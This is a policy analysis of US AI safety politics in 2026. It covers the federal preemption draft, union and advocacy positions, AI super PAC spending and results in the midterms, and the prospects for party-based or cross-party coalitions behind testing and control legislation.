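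Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that labour unions and consumer advocates objected to the draft and that House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The unions evidently did not think federal audits of four developers made up for losing state laws, which cover matters closer to their members' working lives, such as how employers use AI in hiring.

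Unions had already taken part in the fight over the ten-year ban, and Cruz blamed a teachers' union leader, among others, for its defeat. In the 2026 campaign, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors helped fund Guardrails Alliance, a group that campaigned against candidates it considered too close to the AI industry, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). Teaching is fairly exposed to AI, but a union's position is its leaders' decision and doesn't show how members would vote.

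In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter urging the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. These companies employ many programmers, whose jobs are among the most exposed to AI, but the letter was about control over AI development. Its signatories know the technology unusually well and chose to sign, so they are a poor guide to what programmers elsewhere want.

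Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a more drastic measure, a bill to halt new data centres. It draws on anger over power bills and land as well as over AI itself. That anger crosses party lines, and *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* (Janssen, 2026) presents Sanders and Bannon, Trump's former strategist, as unlikely companions in the backlash. But agreeing on a bill is much harder than opposing the same thing. A halt would also take work away from electricians and builders, so it could set some unions against others.

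### What campaign money bought in November 2026

The midterm elections were the first in which groups on several sides of AI policy spent heavily. Most of the money went through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't coordinate with candidates. Estimates of their spending range from $72 million (Gage) to $79 million across 68 congressional seats (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

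Leading the Future, backed by investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules. Public First, with major backing from Anthropic, wants binding safety rules and supports candidates in both parties. Guardrails Alliance and a similar group, Tomorrow Together, try to make taking AI industry money a liability for politicians.

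| Network | General election results that Gage lists |
|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Lost the three competitive races it chose, all with Republican candidates; won safe seats and one Florida seat with a Democrat |
| Public First | Four Democrats won; one of five Republicans won |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | All the candidates they opposed lost |

Gage credits the last two groups with 11 wins out of 11, but both opposed the Ohio Republican Jon Husted, so he is counted twice and there were only ten candidates. Nine of the ten were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave.

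Of the candidates in the table backed by the first two networks, excluding Leading the Future's safe seats, all five Democrats won and seven of the eight Republicans lost. In Florida's 25th district, the industry-funded network backed the Democrat, who won, and the safety network backed the Republican. A candidate's party was therefore a much better guide to the result than their AI backers.

The results do not show that voters rejected AI safety when they rejected Public First's Republican candidates, or that they elected its Democrats because of AI. One of those Democrats, Scott Wiener, wrote SB 53, but he ran in San Francisco, where a Democrat was very likely to win anyway.

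The biggest contest over an AI safety law came in a June Democratic primary for a New York House seat, where party was not a factor. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million in support. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. The industry's money may have helped defeat Bores, but it did not give the nomination to an opponent of safety laws.

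In South Carolina, Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. The Democrat, Annie Andrews, called Graham "Data Center Darline" and won. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes several Democratic victories partly to anger over data centres. Voters sided against the industry on nearly all the local ballot measures, which is firmer evidence of that anger.

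*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that super PACs funded by the crypto and AI industries had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. That figure is less useful for judging AI politics because it doesn't separate AI money from crypto money.

Democrats mostly campaigned on the cost of living. *The AI Election* (2026), a report by Tech Oversight, which campaigns against large technology companies, counted 136 federal and state races with Democratic advertising about technology companies or AI, and put the spending at about $60 million. The advertisements most often tied those companies and data centres to household bills or to corruption in Washington, and less often warned of AI's dangers. The new majority therefore has a clearer mandate on electricity prices than on testing advanced models.

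In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. This doesn't necessarily contradict the surveys in which AI ranked low among voters' priorities, because the exit poll asked about AI by name and a voter can call many things a major factor. The evidence better fits Hashim's (2026) judgement, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, that AI did not decide people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

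### A coalition of exposed occupations

One way to build support for safety legislation is to recruit people whose work AI can do. The best evidence for this is the experiment in which workers watched ChatGPT do their own tasks, and those who felt threatened became more supportive of regulating technology. Unions also give these workers an organisation with money and lobbyists, which people worried about extinction mostly lack. The ELVIS Act shows that an occupation with a clear stake can get a law passed in a Republican state.

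Geography would weaken a coalition built on economic exposure to AI. The most exposed counties mostly vote Democratic, so the coalition would add the most support where representatives already favour regulation. A Republican member of Congress from a farming district will hear from few constituents in exposed jobs, such as analysts or translators.

The larger difficulty is that these workers may want something other than safety rules. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) describes the worker-protection bill that Representatives Greg Casar and Sara Jacobs proposed in August 2026 as a tax programme. Such a law could give a teacher or claims adjuster everything they wanted while developers went on releasing untested models. These workers could also support a weak safety bill if it protected their jobs, or oppose a strong one if it preempted state employment laws, as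 the unions' reaction to the June draft suggests.

Holding a coalition together would probably require a section of the bill on jobs, such as limits on replacing workers or money for those who lose out. That would make the bill much harder to pass. A limit on replacing workers would apply to every employer that uses AI, not just the handful of companies covered by a testing requirement. Colorado's insurers are an example of businesses that use a technology uniting against a bill. Local officials also split by party more over compensation than over safety rules. The easiest concessions are probably retraining, where the party gap was small, and protection for AI company employees who report dangers, which serves both workers and safety.

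### A coalition of both parties on testing and control

Most of the evidence for a cross-party coalition is about voters. Democrats and Republicans support safety tests and an off switch about equally. Of the local officials Hatz and colleagues surveyed, 72% supported rules to make AI systems safe, robust and fair. Obernolte and Trahan's draft shows that a Republican and a Democrat in Congress can agree on audits of the leading developers.

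Few voters choose candidates based on AI safety, so politicians have little electoral reason to act on that agreement. A Republican who ignores it loses almost nothing, while one who defies the president may face a primary challenge. Public First tried to change this by supporting Republicans who favoured safety rules, and most of those candidates lost in November. They probably lost because of their party, but the next Congress will still have fewer Republicans indebted to the safety movement than Public First had hoped.

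Agreement may also fade as the details become clear. Republicans in the Illinois legislature supported disclosure but began to withdraw their support when the next bill called for reports, even though it carried no penalties. Required testing goes further than reporting, and government approval before release goes further still. A coalition that agrees on publishing safety plans could split over who can stop a release.

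Winning Republican votes probably requires preemption of state laws, because the industry and the White House want a single national rulebook. The June draft showed how hard that concession is for others to accept. Unions, consumer groups and many Democrats see state laws as the only protection that exists, and some safety advocates would give up SB 53 and the RAISE Act in exchange for audits they consider too weak.

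How much state law a bill preempts matters as much as whether it preempts any. A bill could override only state laws on testing advanced models and leave in place those on hiring, children and artists' voices. That would answer the objections Blackburn raised in 2025 and give unions less reason to object, but it would also give the industry less than it has asked for.

### A coalition inside one party

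Democratic-run states passed both SB 53 and the RAISE Act, so the one-party approach has the best record of producing laws on severe risks. Its advocates now have a stronger position in Washington. On the morning after the midterms, Hashim wrote that Democrats might win 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats. Hashim expects Congress to pass a bill early in 2027 that would require testing and approval for the most powerful models. Its preemption would be narrower than that of the FRONTIER Act, another proposal by Obernolte and Trahan.

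Even with those majorities, Democrats could not legislate alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so 56 Democrats would need four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each house, which means 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives if every Democrat voted to override. Hashim argues that the defeat will make Republicans more willing to oppose Trump and may make Trump more willing to sign, which is a reasonable guess.

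Democrats also disagree with one another, and one party insider told Irwin and colleagues that the factions were "various tribes warring in the dark". In their account, some progressives want data centre moratoriums and worker protections, while some business-friendly Democrats prefer agreements that share a data centre's benefits with its neighbours. Others would start with popular measures, such as making the disclosure rules in California and New York national. Another group has adopted the safety movement's demands, including independent audits of leading developers.

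Money could deepen these divisions. Guardrails Alliance wants to make the AI industry's money a political liability, while Public First's affiliated nonprofit took $40 million from Anthropic. The two groups opposed the same industry network in 2026, but Guardrails Alliance could next target a Democrat who accepts Public First's help. The candidates it opposed in November included a Democrat, Jimmy Gomez of California.

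Uniting the Democrats would therefore require concessions to several factions at once, and each concession would make the four Republican votes harder to find. A bill that combined testing with a data centre moratorium and a new tax might unite most Democrats but lose every Republican senator. Testing on its own would be easier for Republicans to support, but progressives might ask why their party had used its majority to pass a measure that did nothing for jobs or electricity bills.

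Passing a bill on Democratic votes alone could also turn some Republican voters against AI safety rules. Republicans now support safety tests about as strongly as Democrats do, but they have not yet heard their leaders denounce a Democratic AI law. Research on party cues suggests that some would change their minds if they did. A later Republican majority could then repeal the law with its own voters' approval. Even a few Republican sponsors would make the law harder to present as a Democratic one.

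In June, Trahan was the Democrat who had agreed to suspend state laws in return for audits. By December, Trahan (2026) argued in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that voters had backed guardrails in the midterms and that Democrats could not wait until 2028 to deliver them. The same series includes an essay by Republican Representative Nathaniel Moran, *Republicans can help America win the AI race safely*. Both parties are still offering safety, and the terms for suspending state laws are the most obvious thing left for them to negotiate.
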